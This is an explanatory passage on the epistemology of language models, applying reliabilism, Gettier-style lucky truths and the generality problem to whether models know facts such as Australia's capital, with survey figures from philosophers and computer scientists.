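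The most popular definition, intellectual virtue, is also difficult to apply. It requires a model to aim at the truth, which again raises the dispute about whether training selects for truth, likely text or what raters believe. Fierro and colleagues suggest partial tests, such as checking whether the model can tell reliable training documents from unreliable ones, or whether it recalled an answer rather than guessing it.

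When asked whether language models know anything now, 54 percent of the philosophers said no and 11 percent said yes. The computer scientists were almost evenly split, with 31 percent saying no and 34 percent yes. More people in both groups thought that models could know things in principle, with 24 percent of the philosophers and 55 percent of the computer scientists saying so. The answers are from 2024, when models were much weaker, and they reflect opinions about how to use the word "know" as well as about models.

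### A right answer by luck

According to reliabilism, another well-known view, knowledge is true belief produced by a process that usually produces true beliefs. It suits stored facts because it doesn't require the believer to give reasons. Many adults can't remember how they learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but they still seem to know it. If they do, a model's inability to say which documents it learned from can't show that it lacks knowledge.

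Reliability may not be enough for knowledge, however. In 1963, the philosopher Edmund Gettier argued that a belief can be justified and true and still fall short of knowledge. In an example that Fierro and colleagues retell, John sees a dog in a field and takes it for a sheep. There is also a sheep in the field, but it is hidden from him. His belief that the field contains a sheep is justified and true, but he is right only by luck.

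The same could happen to a language model. Suppose an encyclopedia confuses a minor politician with a namesake and gives the namesake's birthplace, Ballarat. Hundreds of web pages copy the entry, and a model learns the birthplace from them. The politician also happens to have been born in Ballarat, but none of the writers had evidence of this. The model's answer is true. It fits with everything else the model has stored, many training documents state it, and learning birthplaces from encyclopedias is generally reliable. But if the politician had been born in Bendigo, the model would still have answered "Ballarat". Most people would probably say it doesn't know where the politician was born.

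A natural repair is to require a causal chain from the fact to the answer, such that a different fact would have led to a different answer. This rules out the lucky case, because the politician's birth played no part in the model's answer. It doesn't rule out the Canberra case, because the model's answer depends on parliament's choice much as a pupil's does. Anyone who grants that the model believes Canberra is the capital, and that true belief with a reliable chain of this kind is enough for knowledge, should accept that the model knows it.

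Critics can still question whether the process is reliable, because its reliability depends on how it is described. Epistemologists call this the generality problem. The process is very reliable in current models if it is described as answering questions about national capitals, but much less reliable if it is described as answering any question from the weights. Suppose two models learned Australia's capital from the same documents and both name it correctly. When asked for the capital of an invented country, the first names a city just as confidently, while the second answers that it does not recognize the country. The second has a better claim to know Australia's capital, because it can distinguish recalling a fact from inventing one.
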